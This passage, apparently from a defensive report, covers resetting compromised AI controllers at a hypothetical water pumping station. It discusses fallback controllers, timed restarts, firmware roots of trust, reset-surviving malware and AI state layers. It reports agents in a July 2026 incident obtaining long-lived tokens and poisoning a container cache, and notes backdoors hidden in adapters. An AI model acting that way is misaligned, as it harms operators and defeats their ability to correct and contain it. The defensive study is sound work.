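Simplex normally gives full control to one controller at a time. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead proposes a weighted mixture of both controllers' commands. A mixture would be a poor choice when one controller is under suspicion, since its commands would still affect the equipment.

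### Retraining a neural controller during the fallback

In the original Simplex design, once the fallback controller takes over, the main controller stays off until someone re-enables it by hand. Neural Simplex, the version for neural network controllers, retrains the network while the fallback is running and then automatically returns control to the network.

During the fallback, the network runs in *shadow mode*, proposing a command at each step that the equipment does not carry out. A training module simulates one step of what the command would have done. If the result lies outside the recoverable region, the command gets a large penalty (20,000 points for the rover). Otherwise, its score depends on how well it performs the task. The module then adjusts the network's weights. It never trains the network on the fallback controller's commands, because the network would then learn to imitate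 a controller that is safe but not very good at the task.

The network must pass a stricter test to regain control than to keep it. At top speed, the network loses control of the rover when an obstacle comes within 0.41 metres and regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover could cover in five time steps. Without a gap like this, control might keep switching between the two controllers.

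Phan and colleagues ran the rover 10,000 times through a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback controller took over in 456 runs, during which the network received about 71,000 updates. They then tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting points:

| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered the fallback | 100 | 79 | 8 |
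| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 22 |

Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates concentrated on situations where the rover was getting into trouble. For the artificial pancreas, the team deliberately started with a badly trained network. The fallback controller took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

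In another experiment, they trained networks to balance a pendulum in two ways. In one, a filter replaced each unsafe command with a safe one from the fallback controller, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own unsafe command, with a penalty attached. The networks trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, and the penalised networks did so in none. If the water company's records for the monthly retraining show only what the pumps did, and leave out the commands that a decision module rejected, the next model may never learn that those commands were wrong.

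Neural Simplex repairs a controller that has not learned enough, a milder problem than a compromise. It assumes an accurate simulator and a complete view of the equipment's state. An intruder could make the network propose harmless commands in shadow mode until the network regains control. The decision module would still stop the tank from overflowing, but the tank's recoverable region does not account for stolen passwords or changes to the alarm unit's threshold. For a suspected compromise, the older rule that a person must re-enable the controller seems better.

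### Restarting on a timer

Simplex takes the equipment away from a compromised controller but leaves the controller running. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, propose restarting the computer regularly from a clean copy of its software, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. They rely on inertia. Even an attacker with full control needs time to overheat a warehouse or overfill a tank, and if the restart always comes sooner, the attacker never gets that far. Their cycle runs as follows:

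1. A separate timer restarts the computer, which loads its software from read-only storage.
2. The network and debugging ports stay off, so the computer can reach only its sensors and the equipment it controls. The designers call this the *secure execution interval*.
3. A simple safety controller steadies the equipment while a second program calculates how long the next restart can wait.
4. The program sends the answer to the timer, which accepts one setting per restart and ignores any others.
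5. The ports open, the main controller starts, and the system works normally until the timer runs out.

If the equipment is so close to its limit that no waiting time is safe, the computer stays at the third step until the safety controller has moved the equipment further from the limit. Like the relay box in the earlier design for the station, the timer is out of reach of the software it has to stop. In the prototype, the timer was a cheap microcontroller connected to the main computer's restart pin.

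The calculation assumes the worst, namely that an attacker takes over the moment the ports open and then issues the most harmful commands the equipment can carry out. Call the waiting time δ and the time the computer needs to reboot *T*. A value of δ is safe if it meets three conditions:

- No sequence of commands can push the equipment past its limits within δ + *T*.
- From wherever the equipment is by then, the safety controller can keep it inside the limits.
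- Within a fixed time, the safety controller can bring it back into the recoverable region.

The reboot counts as time under the attacker's control because the motors and valves keep following the last command they received. The program tries longer and shorter values of the waiting time, δ, and keeps one it can show is safe. It repeats the calculation after every restart, so δ shrinks when the equipment is near its limits and grows when it is farther from them.

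### The calculation for the tank

Suppose the tank's level is 3.5 metres and its limit is 5 metres. In the worst case, with both pumps running and the outlet closed, the level rises by 0.1 metres a minute and reaches the limit in 15 minutes (1.5 ÷ 0.1). A restart takes 4 minutes, during which the pumps keep running, so it must begin within 11 minutes, provided the fallback controller stops the rise as soon as it takes over.

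If the restart takes 20 minutes, there is no safe time to begin it, because the tank would overflow for the last five minutes even if the restart began at once. A large model could plausibly need 20 minutes to load its weights and pass some checks.

| Level at the start (m) | Minutes until 5 m | Latest start, 4-minute restart | Latest start, 20-minute restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35 | 31 min | 15 min |
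| 2.5 | 25 | 21 min | 5 min |
| 3.0 | 20 | 16 min | At once |
| 3.5 | 15 | 11 min | Already too late |
| 4.7 | 3 | Already too late | Already too late |

The last row is close to what the engineer faced, since the tank was almost full when both pumps started. Restarting the computer would not have prevented an overflow. The company could keep the level below 3 metres, but then the town would have a smaller reserve whenever the pumps stopped. It would be better to put the fallback controller on separate hardware, so that it can take over within seconds and the length of the restart hardly matters.

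Even then, the handover has to come early enough. If the tank is full at 5 metres, the checker's 95 per cent limit is 4.75 metres. The relay box may then take its full three minutes to disconnect the AI controller, and pumping for that long would raise the level to 5.05 metres. The tank would overflow even though every component had worked as designed. To prevent this, the limit would have to be 94 per cent or less, or the relay box's count would have to be shorter.

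The assumption that the rise stops immediately also needs checking. If the fallback controller takes two minutes to stop the water, the 11 minutes become 9. If the attack has raised the level to 5 metres, the next cycle would start with no margin, so the fallback controller must keep control until the level is back at 3.5 metres. That takes 75 minutes if the town draws 0.02 metres a minute. Under continuous attack, the AI controller would run the pumps for 11 minutes in every 90. Without an attack, and with the level steady, it would run them for 11 minutes in every 15, which is still a lot of restarting for a controller meant to plan a day's pumping.

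### The helicopter and the warehouse

Abdi and colleagues tested their design on two systems with very different amounts of inertia. One was a real laboratory helicopter, a two-fan rig that can tilt, climb and travel but must not hit the surface below. The other was a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30°C. The same physical computer controlled both.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
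|---|---|---|
| Longest safe wait before a restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds (about 1 hour 44 minutes) |
| Reboot time | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Average time the main controller was available | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The researchers launched three attacks on the helicopter. The first killed the main controller at a random moment, and the second fed it false readings. In the third, the attacker took over as soon as the ports opened and switched off the fans. The helicopter never hit the surface, but it made no progress during the third attack because the computer spent nearly all its time rebooting or recovering. In the warehouse, the attacker turned on both heaters when it was 45°C outside, and the controller restarted before the room reached 30°C.

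The guarantee assumes that the stored software contains nothing malicious, that attackers can get in only through a port, and that nobody has tampered with the sensors. These assumptions fit the case of an intruder at the pumping station well. If the main controller had instead learned a bad habit in training, the stored copy would contain it and every restart would bring it back. The tank still would not overflow, because the calculation already assumes the main controller might issue any command. A faulty level sensor is worse. If it reads 3.5 metres when the true level is 4.2, the program will allow 11 minutes before the next restart when only 4 are safe.

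The guarantee also covers only physical damage. An intruder with 11 minutes and a network connection can still steal passwords, and some compromises survive a restart.

### Recovery designs compared on a simulated road

The tank calculation multiplies the time the equipment spends in each condition by how fast that condition can use up the safety margin, then adds the results. Al Maruf and colleagues generalize this method. They divide a system's time into conditions such as normal, corrupted, restarting and under the safety controller, and work out how long it can stay in each. They also require the system to regain its margin before the next attack, just as the tank has to drain to 3.5 metres.

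The test case is a simulated vehicle that must follow another at a distance of at least 2 units. It starts 3 units behind, and its controller issues a command every tenth of a second. Vehicles respond less directly than tanks because braking changes the speed first and the distance later, so the gap kept shrinking for a while after a sound controller had taken over.

| Design | What triggers recovery | Share of a worst-case cycle under a sound controller | Largest loss of distance |
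|---|---|---|---|
| BFT++ (several controllers with different software, one kept as a backup) | A crash in one controller | 50% | 0.109 |
| Reactive restart | A crash in the only controller | 33% | 0.090 |
| Timed restart with a safety controller, as in the 2017 design | A timer | 20% | 0.132 |
| YOLO (timed restart, no safety controller) | A timer | 0% | 0.115 |

YOLO, short for "You Only Live Once", repeatedly ran the controller for half a second and then switched it off for half a second. In the worst case, an attacker had control whenever the controller was on. The vehicle still kept its distance because it slowed down by itself while the controller was off, but an aircraft would tolerate these interruptions less well.

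The two designs that wait for a crash do best in this table, but they depend on the attack causing one. BFT++ gives its controllers different software so that an exploit written for one version will crash another. This makes sense against attacks that exploit flaws in how a program uses memory. But neither a misleading instruction in a language model's input nor a habit learned in training would cause a crash, so the timed designs are more relevant for an AI controller, even though they give up more performance.

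The figures come from one simulation that used different settings for each design, so small differences between them mean little. The method also seems cautious, because for BFT++ it required 0.8 units of spare distance at the start of each attack, while the simulated attack used about 0.11.

### Resets on a schedule

A company that does not trust its alarms can restart or reset its controller at fixed times. The cost depends mostly on what each reset erases. If, as in the earlier figures, a compromise happens on one night in 1,000 and does $300,000 of harm each time, the water company would expect to lose about $110,000 a year. A full reset costs it $60,000, so monthly resets would cost $720,000 a year, more than they could save even if they prevented every loss. Restarting from a clean copy that keeps what the controller has learned might cost $100 in lost efficiency, or $36,500 a year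 if done every night.

Frequent restarts do not always help. Suppose an attacker has probability *q* of causing damage between one restart and the next. If each interval is a fresh attempt, the probability of damage within *n* intervals is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If the attack needs longer than one interval, *q* is zero and the attack never succeeds. But if the system restarts nightly and *q* is 1 per cent, the probability of damage within 100 nights is 63 per cent. Restarting can even make matters worse for a time. Abdi and colleagues describe a hypothetical system on which attacks tend to succeed either soon after it starts or much later, so each restart exposes it to the early danger again.

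### FlipIt and the attacker's costs

A schedule may also deter attackers. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can seize it at any moment, but each move carries a fixed penalty, expressed as an amount of time. Neither knows who holds the resource until they next move. A player's score is the fraction of time they hold the resource, minus their average penalty per unit of time. An attack with a 10-day penalty is therefore worth making only if it gives the attacker more than 10 days of control.

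Suppose the defender resets at regular intervals and the attacker does not know when. On average, an attack then happens halfway through an interval and gives the attacker control for the remaining half. If the effort of an attack is equivalent to *k* days of control, attacking is worthwhile only when the interval is longer than 2*k* days. For example, if *k* is 10, resetting more often than every 20 days makes an attack take more effort than the control is worth.

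An attacker who learns when the last reset was can do better by striking right after the next one and keeping control for almost the whole interval. The defender must then reset more often than every *k*, or every 10 days. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues set out both thresholds in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* and recommend fast resets for resources too valuable to lose even briefly.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each reset takes away from the defender. If a reset is equivalent to losing one day of control, resetting every 10 days uses up a tenth of the resource's value. If it is equivalent to losing 10 days, the defender keeps the attacker out but gains nothing. Suppose the two sides choose their intervals independently, and each reset is equivalent to losing one day for the defender and each attack to losing 10 for the attacker. In equilibrium, the defender resets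 every 20 days and the attacker strikes about once every 200. The attacker holds the resource 5 per cent of the time but gains nothing overall. The defender does better the less each reset takes away, so Bowers and colleagues favour virtual machines, simulated computers that an operator can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes.

A defender who cannot reset fast enough to drive away a well-informed attacker should reset at unpredictable times. If the gaps between resets follow an exponential distribution, the attacker cannot use the time since the last reset to predict the next one. Bowers and colleagues report that the defender's score under this strategy rises from about 0.13 when both sides' costs are equal to 0.75 when attacks cost four times as much as resets. Adding a fixed pause before each random wait improves the scores slightly, to between 0.15 and 0.85, though nobody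 had found the best strategy. An exponential distribution sometimes produces very long gaps, so to protect the tank the water company would have to cap each gap at the latest safe time, which is 11 minutes when the level is 3.5 metres.

FlipIt assumes that a reset always takes back the whole resource. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, keeps the rule that no player can control only part of it. This assumption fits AI systems poorly, because a reset may recover only some of the layers where a system holds state. van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variant in which each side has one move that takes little effort and one that takes more. For example, the defender's easier move, patching a machine, fails against an attacker who used an unknown flaw, but the harder one, reinstalling its software, works.

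The model also uses the same level of effort for every attack. In practice, the second attack may take far less effort than the first, because a restart doesn't fix the weakness the intruder used. If an hour of control is enough to make a repeat attack worthwhile, the company would have to restart every hour to deter a well-informed attacker. Changing the maintenance password at each restart would make repeat attacks harder, as would varying how the software arranges its memory, which Abdi's team did in its prototype.

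The FlipIt calculation does not cover an attacker who wants to flood the site once and does not care how long the control lasts. It also does not cover a fault from training, because no one is spending resources on it. In both cases, the station has to rely on the tank's own limits and on a fallback controller that takes over in time.

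## Resetting the machine, from firmware to physical access

Restarting a machine from a stored copy of its software removes a compromise only if the copy is clean and the machine loads it. The helicopter experiments met both conditions by design, because the software was in read-only storage and a separate timer forced the restart. The computer at the pumping station, like most computers, can rewrite its own storage, so an intruder with full control of it may be able to change what it loads at the next restart.

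### Real and fake resets

When the station's computer gets power, it starts in stages:

1. Boot firmware on the main board wakes the processor, the memory and the disk.
2. The firmware finds a small program on the disk, the loader, and runs it.
3. The loader starts the operating system, which starts the control program and the harness.
4. The harness loads the model's weights, and the AI controller begins to run.

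Each stage of startup chooses what runs next, so an intruder in the boot firmware can tamper with everything that starts later. An intruder who has compromised only the control program may be unable to reach the firmware.

In a factory reset, a recovery program erases the disk and copies a stored image onto it, but often leaves the boot firmware unchanged. How much the company can trust the result depends largely on where the image comes from.

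| Where the image is | What must be sound | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden part of the same disk | The disk and the recovery program | An intruder who controls the disk may have changed the image |
| A separate, write-protected chip | The chip and the firmware that reads it | The image may be years old |
| A memory stick or new disk | The stick or disk, and the boot firmware | Somebody has to bring it |
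| A server on the network | The server, and the program that checks the download | It is no use if the machine cannot connect |

Compromised software that runs the recovery program can also fake a reset by skipping the copying, showing the usual progress bar and reporting success. The engineer would see a restart, a factory welcome screen and the right version number, all produced by the software she was trying to remove. Having the machine check its own files doesn't help, for the same reason that a compromised controller's self-check doesn't. The reset has to start from something the suspect software cannot alter.

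### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's Special Publication 800-193 covers the lowest layer of this problem. In the public draft, Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, set out three principles for a machine's firmware and for the settings it needs to run securely:

- Protection keeps them from unauthorised change, mainly by accepting only updates that carry a valid digital signature.
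- Detection finds corruption that has got through anyway, for example by checking the firmware's signature before the machine runs it.
- Recovery restores a sound version, either when the machine detects corruption or when an authorised person orders it.

NIST issued the final version the following May and announced it in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018). Some machines can detect corruption but cannot recover from it. They may still refuse to start and alert an administrator, which at the pumping station would mean running on the fallback controller until someone came.

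All three principles depend on the root of trust. Regenscheid writes that its misbehaviour "cannot be detected", so the owner's confidence in it has to come from how the maker built it. Makers usually either put it in memory that nothing can rewrite, where they cannot fix bugs, or verify every change to it. The root of trust then checks the next piece of firmware, which checks the one after that, forming a *chain of trust*. Under the draft, a successful attack on the firmware must not be enough to defeat the part that detects such attacks.

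A valid signature shows who made a firmware image but is weak evidence that the image is safe. Old firmware still has a valid signature after attackers discover a hole in it, so an attacker may try to reinstall it, or an owner may do so by accident. Regenscheid warns that a recovery that only rewrites the vulnerable version can lead to a cycle of attack and recovery. An attacker who steals the maker's signing key can also sign malicious firmware.

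Settings are harder to check than code. A pump drive can reject a maximum speed outside its permitted range, but it will accept one that is within the range and wrong for the particular pump.

A computer also contains more firmware than most owners realise. Regenscheid notes that one computer may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with programmable firmware, including those in the network card, the disk, the graphics processor, the power supply and even some fans. Some of these depend on another part of the machine to check or repair them. A reset that restores the main board's firmware may leave the network card's firmware unchanged.

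### The dispute over Ivanti's factory reset

The best-documented disagreement over whether a factory reset works concerns Ivanti Connect Secure, a gateway that gives employees remote access to their organisation's internal network. Attackers had been exploiting flaws in it since at least early December 2023. On 29 February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and partners in four other countries issued a warning, *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure*.

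According to the advisory, CISA found while responding to real incidents that Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool, which looks for altered files, had missed compromises. Investigators discovered backdoors on gateways where the tool had reported no mismatches, and evidence that intruders had removed traces of their activity.

The other finding came from a laboratory test in which CISA's researchers ran the virtual-machine version of the gateway on a network without internet access. They used the known flaws to gain root-level access, meaning full control of the operating system, and got past the integrity check. They concluded that an attacker may be able to keep that access through factory resets and upgrades. CISA advised owners to assume that a sophisticated attacker could remain dormant on a reset gateway for any length of time, and to weigh that risk when deciding whether to keep using it.

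Ivanti replied that the laboratory technique would not work in practice, because an attacker trying it remotely on a customer's live gateway would lose the connection and gain nothing. Neither Ivanti nor its security and government partners knew of any attacker who had remained after a customer installed the updates and completed a reset. Investigators had seen a few attempts, all unsuccessful.

The two positions are compatible. CISA showed that a reset could fail on a test copy of the product, and Ivanti claimed that a remote attacker could not exploit this. The absence of known cases is fairly weak support for Ivanti, since the tool that owners used to look for them had already missed real intrusions. The argument about the lost connection is stronger, because CISA had not tried its technique on a customer's live gateway. But Ivanti also changed its advice. It said, without blaming attackers,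 that resets of virtual gateways "have not been consistently successful", and it told customers who had not yet completed one to install a new build instead.

Ivanti's argument also assumes that the attacker is remote. An agent already running on the machine with administrator rights would have no connection to lose. CISA did not test this case, so it is only a reason for caution with AI systems.

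CISA continued to recommend factory resets. When attackers exploited another Ivanti flaw in January 2025, it told owners to reset their gateways even if they found no sign of compromise. It told those who did find signs to disconnect the gateway, isolate it, replace its keys and passwords, and investigate before returning it to service. That March, CISA described RESURGE, malware for the same gateways that survives reboots and manipulates integrity checks. For the highest confidence, it recommended a factory reset, using "an external known clean image" for cloud and virtual systems. The image must be external because an intruder may have altered anything stored on the gateway.

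The 2024 advisory similarly recommends that buyers prefer equipment they can restore from trusted media. If the software can modify the tool that checks it, buyers can establish a root of trust only by sending the equipment back to its maker.

### Firewalls that owners had to unplug

In April 2026 the same problem appeared in another maker's equipment, this time in successful real-world attacks. CISA (2026) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned about FIRESTARTER, a backdoor in Cisco firewalls that survives reboots and firmware updates. The attackers got in through flaws that Cisco patched in September 2025, but installing the patch after a break-in did not remove the backdoor. According to SecurityWeek, at least one US federal agency had an infected firewall.

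*New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes malware that survived a normal restart because it used the orderly shutdown to set itself up to run again. Cutting the power left it no time to do this. Cisco confirmed that its shutdown, reboot and reload commands would not remove the malware and that someone had to pull out the power cord. Cisco treated this as a stopgap, since sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk, and strongly recommended reinstalling the software from a fresh image. It also told owners of a compromised firewall to distrust the whole configuration and replace every password, certificate and key.

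FedRAMP (2026), which authorises cloud services for the US government, ordered providers to unplug affected firewalls by 29 April because "a reboot is not sufficient to expunge the malware". CISA had told federal agencies not to cut the power until they had collected evidence from memory, which unplugging would erase. WaterISAC's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor and Updated Emergency Directive for CISCO Firepower* passed both warnings to water companies.

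Cisco's virtual firewalls were not vulnerable to this implant, but Ivanti's virtual gateways were the ones that had problems with resets, so neither virtual nor physical devices are safer as a rule. A rebuild is the more cautious choice for both. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* reports on another 2026 directive, which covered Cisco equipment that manages networks across many sites. In it, CISA told agencies to rebuild their infrastructure if they found that an intruder had gained root access.

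These cases all involve network equipment and human attackers. Nobody has reported an AI system surviving a factory reset in this way. The cases matter for the third premise, though, because an AI controller runs on ordinary computers behind ordinary firewalls. The water company could reset the controller's computer perfectly and still leave an intruder in the firewall.

### What a person on site can do

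A technician at the station can do things that nobody can reliably do over a suspect network. She can press a button, pull the plug, start the computer from a disk she has brought, or replace the machine with a spare and take the old one away for examination.

The button matters because malware cannot press it. Regenscheid uses the term *unambiguous physical presence* for a signal from a local user that malware cannot fake. A dedicated button or a jumper on the circuit board can provide this signal, but a remote console cannot, since software could fake its messages. The signal also has to reach the firmware without passing through anything the malware controls. One solution is for the firmware to accept the signal only in the first moments after power-on, before other software has started.

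Industrial controllers can apply the same idea in reverse. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes devices with a physical switch between a "run mode" and a "program mode". While the switch is on "run", the device blocks all critical changes, whoever requests them. At the station, such a switch on the alarm unit would have stopped the AI controller from raising the high-water threshold.

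MITRE also warns that equipment needing an on-site visit is hard to manage in remote places, that responses and updates take longer, and that the switch offers little protection where physical security is poor.

Physical presence also shows only that a person pressed the button, and that person may have been following the wrong instructions. The station's controller can create work orders in the maintenance system, so a compromised controller could in principle issue one for switching the alarm unit to "program", and the technician would have no reason to doubt it. The company would have to confirm such jobs by telephone, using a number that did not come from the work order.

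### Four hundred stations

Resetting one controller by hand is an inconvenience, but resetting hundreds can take days. Suppose the supplier has installed the same controller at 400 stations and every one needs a visit. At 3 hours each, the job takes 1,200 crew-hours, so 20 crews need 60 working hours, or seven and a half eight-hour days. This estimate may be optimistic, because the round trip alone takes 3 hours for a station ninety minutes from the nearest technician. If the average rises to 4 hours a site, the job takes 80 working hours.

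| Stations that need a visit | Crew-hours | Working hours for 20 crews | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,200 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 300 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 60 | 3 | 0.4 |

The last station in this queue has to run its pumps on the fallback controller for more than a week, so a safe state that lasts two hours is not enough. The second premise therefore gets harder to satisfy as the number of compromised stations grows. The order of visits should depend on how long each station's fallback can last, starting with the shortest.

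Something like this happened on a far larger scale on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, the security company that now also sells a kill switch for agents, distributed a faulty update that made Windows computers crash as they started. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were down. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines crashed again before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start each of these in a restricted mode and delete a file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find and type in a 48-digit recovery key. Ten days after the outage began, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online.

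That was an easy case in some respects. Nobody had attacked the machines, the company identified the faulty file within hours, and removing it took minutes. After a real compromise, crews would also have to ask whether they could trust what the machine reported about its own condition. Even in July 2024, the repair was easier for administrators of virtual machines, who could attach the broken machine's disk to a healthy one and fix it there without traveling to any hardware.

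### Remote recovery and its risks

Microsoft's main answer to the 2024 outage was Quick Machine Recovery, which it announced that November and released for Windows 11 in 2025. If a computer repeatedly fails to start, it switches to a separate recovery environment, connects to the network, and looks for a fix from Microsoft. During the outage, this would have saved many people from having to travel to the affected computers. It is less useful against a compromise, because a compromised computer may start normally and never trigger the recovery.

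Servers have for years had a more powerful tool, the *baseboard management controller*, a small separate processor through which administrators can control a server even when its operating system is not running. With one in the station's computer, the engineer on call could reinstall everything from home. But an intruder who reached the controller might be able to do the same, and erasing the server's disk would not remove the intruder from the controller. In the CrowdStrike outage, one bad file reached millions of machines through a trusted channel in little over an hour, which gives an idea of what an attacker with such a channel could do.

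Regenscheid recommends that a device support both local and network-assisted recovery, because the network may be down. Downloaded images should carry signatures so the device can reject any that were altered in transit. Signatures do not stop someone with legitimate access or a stolen password from ordering hundreds of unnecessary resets.

A rough calculation shows how secure the channel has to be. Suppose the supplier expects to need a mass reset once in ten years, each visit costs $600, and each station loses $1,000 for every working day it waits. Visiting all 400 stations costs $240,000. With an average wait of 3.75 days, the stations lose $1.5 million. A remote channel that replaced all the visits would therefore save $1.74 million per mass reset, or an average of $174,000 a year.

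Suppose an attacker who captures the channel can install any software and do $300,000 of harm at each station, the earlier estimate for a compromised controller. The total harm is $120 million, so the channel pays for itself only if the yearly probability of such an attack is below 174,000 ÷ 120,000,000, or about 0.15 per cent.

The supplier can improve these odds by restricting the channel, for example to a single command that tells a station to reload an image it already holds in write-protected storage. An attacker could still force every station to reset, but that would cost $60,000 per station, or $24 million in total, and the tolerable probability would rise to about 0.7 per cent a year. Technicians would have to update the stored image on their ordinary maintenance visits, and between visits it might contain a vulnerability that attackers know about. If the supplier also required two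 people to approve the command and limited it to 20 stations an hour, staff would have a chance to notice an attack before it reached every station.

### Machines nobody can reach

Nobody can send a technician to a spacecraft, so its designers have to build in whatever it needs to recover from a fault. Typical designs include a backup computer, a basic program in permanent memory, and a timer that switches to other equipment if no command arrives from Earth within a set period.

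In November 2023, the Voyager 1 probe stopped sending readable data. NASA's engineers traced the fault to a failed memory chip in one of its computers, split the affected code into pieces and stored them elsewhere in that computer's memory. They restored readable engineering data in April 2024. Signals took about 22.5 hours each way, so the engineers waited almost two days to see the result of each attempt.

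Voyager 1 was broken, not compromised, and its working parts still responded to commands. If an intruder controlled the only computer that receives commands, the engineers would have to rely on hardware that the computer could not override, such as an independent timer that cuts its power and reloads it from permanent memory. They would have to decide to include that hardware before launch. A sensor on the seabed or a pump in a flooded mine would need the same decision before it is installed.

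### Models that run on many servers

A large AI model may have no single machine to reset. A provider runs copies of it on hundreds or thousands of servers, and management software automatically replaces any copy that disappears. The operator can easily replace a virtual server by deleting it and starting another from an image stored elsewhere. But the customer who rents it cannot inspect or reset the hardware underneath, so the cloud provider is effectively the customer's root of trust. That hardware also includes the graphics processors, which do most of the model's computation and each have their own firmware.

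Operators who reset servers one after another may never clean them all. Suppose all 1,000 servers are compromised, operators reset 50 of them an hour, and each compromised server breaks into a randomly chosen server every four hours. As more servers become clean, a larger share of these attacks hit a clean one. When 724 servers are still compromised, they make 181 attacks an hour, and about 28 per cent of these, or 50, compromise a clean server again, which is as many as the operators reset in that time.

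Isolating every server from the others before resetting any of them solves this, and the work then takes 20 hours. The operators also have to pause the management software, or it may start new copies from an old image while they work. And they need a complete list of the servers, which is harder to compile than it sounds. Even a laboratory looking for its own models can overlook one, as OpenAI did with the checkpoint its staff found still running on 29 July.

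Small failure rates also add up. If each of 1,000 resets independently works 99.9 per cent of the time, the probability that all of them work is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one server remains compromised. The operators should therefore keep the servers isolated from one another until they have checked each one from outside. Even then, every clean server will load its weights from a shared store, so a fault in those weights would return to all 1,000 at once.

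## Resetting the AI's weights, memory and connections

A clean machine still has to load a model, whose weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Each time the model runs, it uses those weights and its current input, such as the night's sensor readings, to calculate a probability for each possible output. Restarting clears the working memory but doesn't change the weights, so the same readings, instructions and notes would give the same probabilities as before.

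A fault that survives a reset can be hard to see from outside. Suppose training has given the pumping station's controller a bad habit that appears on one night in 400. If the company reloads the same weights, the controller has a 98 per cent chance of getting through its first week without incident (0.9975⁷), so a quiet week would give the engineer almost no evidence that the reset had removed the habit.

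### Eight places to reset

The AI itself can also carry a compromise outside its weights, such as in its memory or connections. Each of these places needs its own kind of reset, which some ordinary process can undo.

| Layer | How a compromise lives there | What resets it | What can put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training has built in the behaviour | An older checkpoint or a different model | Retraining on the same records |
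| Adapters | Small add-on weights alter the model | Removing or replacing the adapter | A settings file that downloads it again |
| Prompts and settings | Someone, or the agent, has changed the standing instructions | Reinstalling a reviewed version | A startup script that rewrites them |
| Memory | A note misleads the model | Rebuilding the notes from records of known origin | A summary that repeats the note, or another agent's copy |
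| Retrieval stores | A document contains false facts or hidden instructions | Deleting the document and rebuilding the index | The next import from the same source |
| Installed skills | A package contains a harmful step | Reinstalling from a fixed list of versions | An automatic update |
| Credentials | Somebody has copied a password or key | Revoking it on every server that accepts it | A signing key that makes new ones |
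| Files in other systems | The agent has left a job, an account or a message | Finding and removing each one | Any agent that reads or copies it |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fits a model to a particular job. LoRA, a common type, replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If the short sides of *B* and *A* are 8 numbers long, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) names LoRA as a particular concern for planted behaviour. If the supplier used a LoRA adapter to fit a shared model to the station, the company could find the base weights identical to the originals and miss the fault in the adapter.

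An adapter is easy to remove while it is a separate file. But suppliers sometimes merge it into the model by saving *W* + *BA* as the new weights. Undoing the merge requires an exact copy of the adapter or an earlier copy of *W*.

Prompts and settings can matter as much as the weights. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. Restoring the maker's default settings therefore carries its own risk, because it would remove any instructions the water company has added over 14 months to keep the controller cautious.

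A *skill* is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The code usually runs with the agent's own permissions, so a harmful skill can do whatever the agent can. Retrieval stores normally keep documents as indexed fragments, which can remain searchable after someone deletes the original.

Credentials can outlast many resets. On 9 July, agents at OpenAI obtained access tokens for the company's software store that were valid for a year. Later attempts to use this access to gain administrator rights failed. Also on 9 July, the agents altered the store's cache so that the name of a trusted container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) pointed to an image they had supplied. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it, but a responder who rebuilt a test machine using the trusted name to fetch the image from the cache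 could have installed the agents' version.

### Notes that come back

A memory can be correct and still cause trouble. Suppose the controller once wrote "if the flow drops, close and reopen the outlet valve". This is good advice when the valve is sticking, but bad when both pumps are running and the tank is almost full. Such a memory could explain one of the things the engineer saw at 2.40. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe this as a general problem for agents that learn from their own work. Information that was harmless in one setting becomes harmful when the agent applies it more widely or gives it more authority.

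By the time anyone notices the note, the controller may have copied it into a summary, turned the summary into a standing rule, and acted on the rule in ways that the supplier will use for next month's training. Deleting the note undoes none of this. Chen and colleagues, whose survey draws on 683 papers, found plenty of work on keeping bad influences out and blocking them locally, but little on repairing what those influences have already produced or checking the agent after it starts learning again. They also point out that one successful route is enough to demonstrate an attack, whereas a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the influence could become active again.

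Other agents can also put a bad note back. Suppose the supplier's 400 controllers share what they learn. Many synchronisation programs send an entry to any copy that lacks it, unless they find a marker showing that it was deleted. If the company restored the station's notes from a backup made before the bad note, the restored copy would have no deletion marker, so the next synchronisation would copy the note back from another station.

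Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, proposes an order of work that allows for this:

1. Revoke the agents' credentials, block outgoing connections, stop synchronisation and automatic forwarding, isolate the affected machines, and make shared storage read-only.
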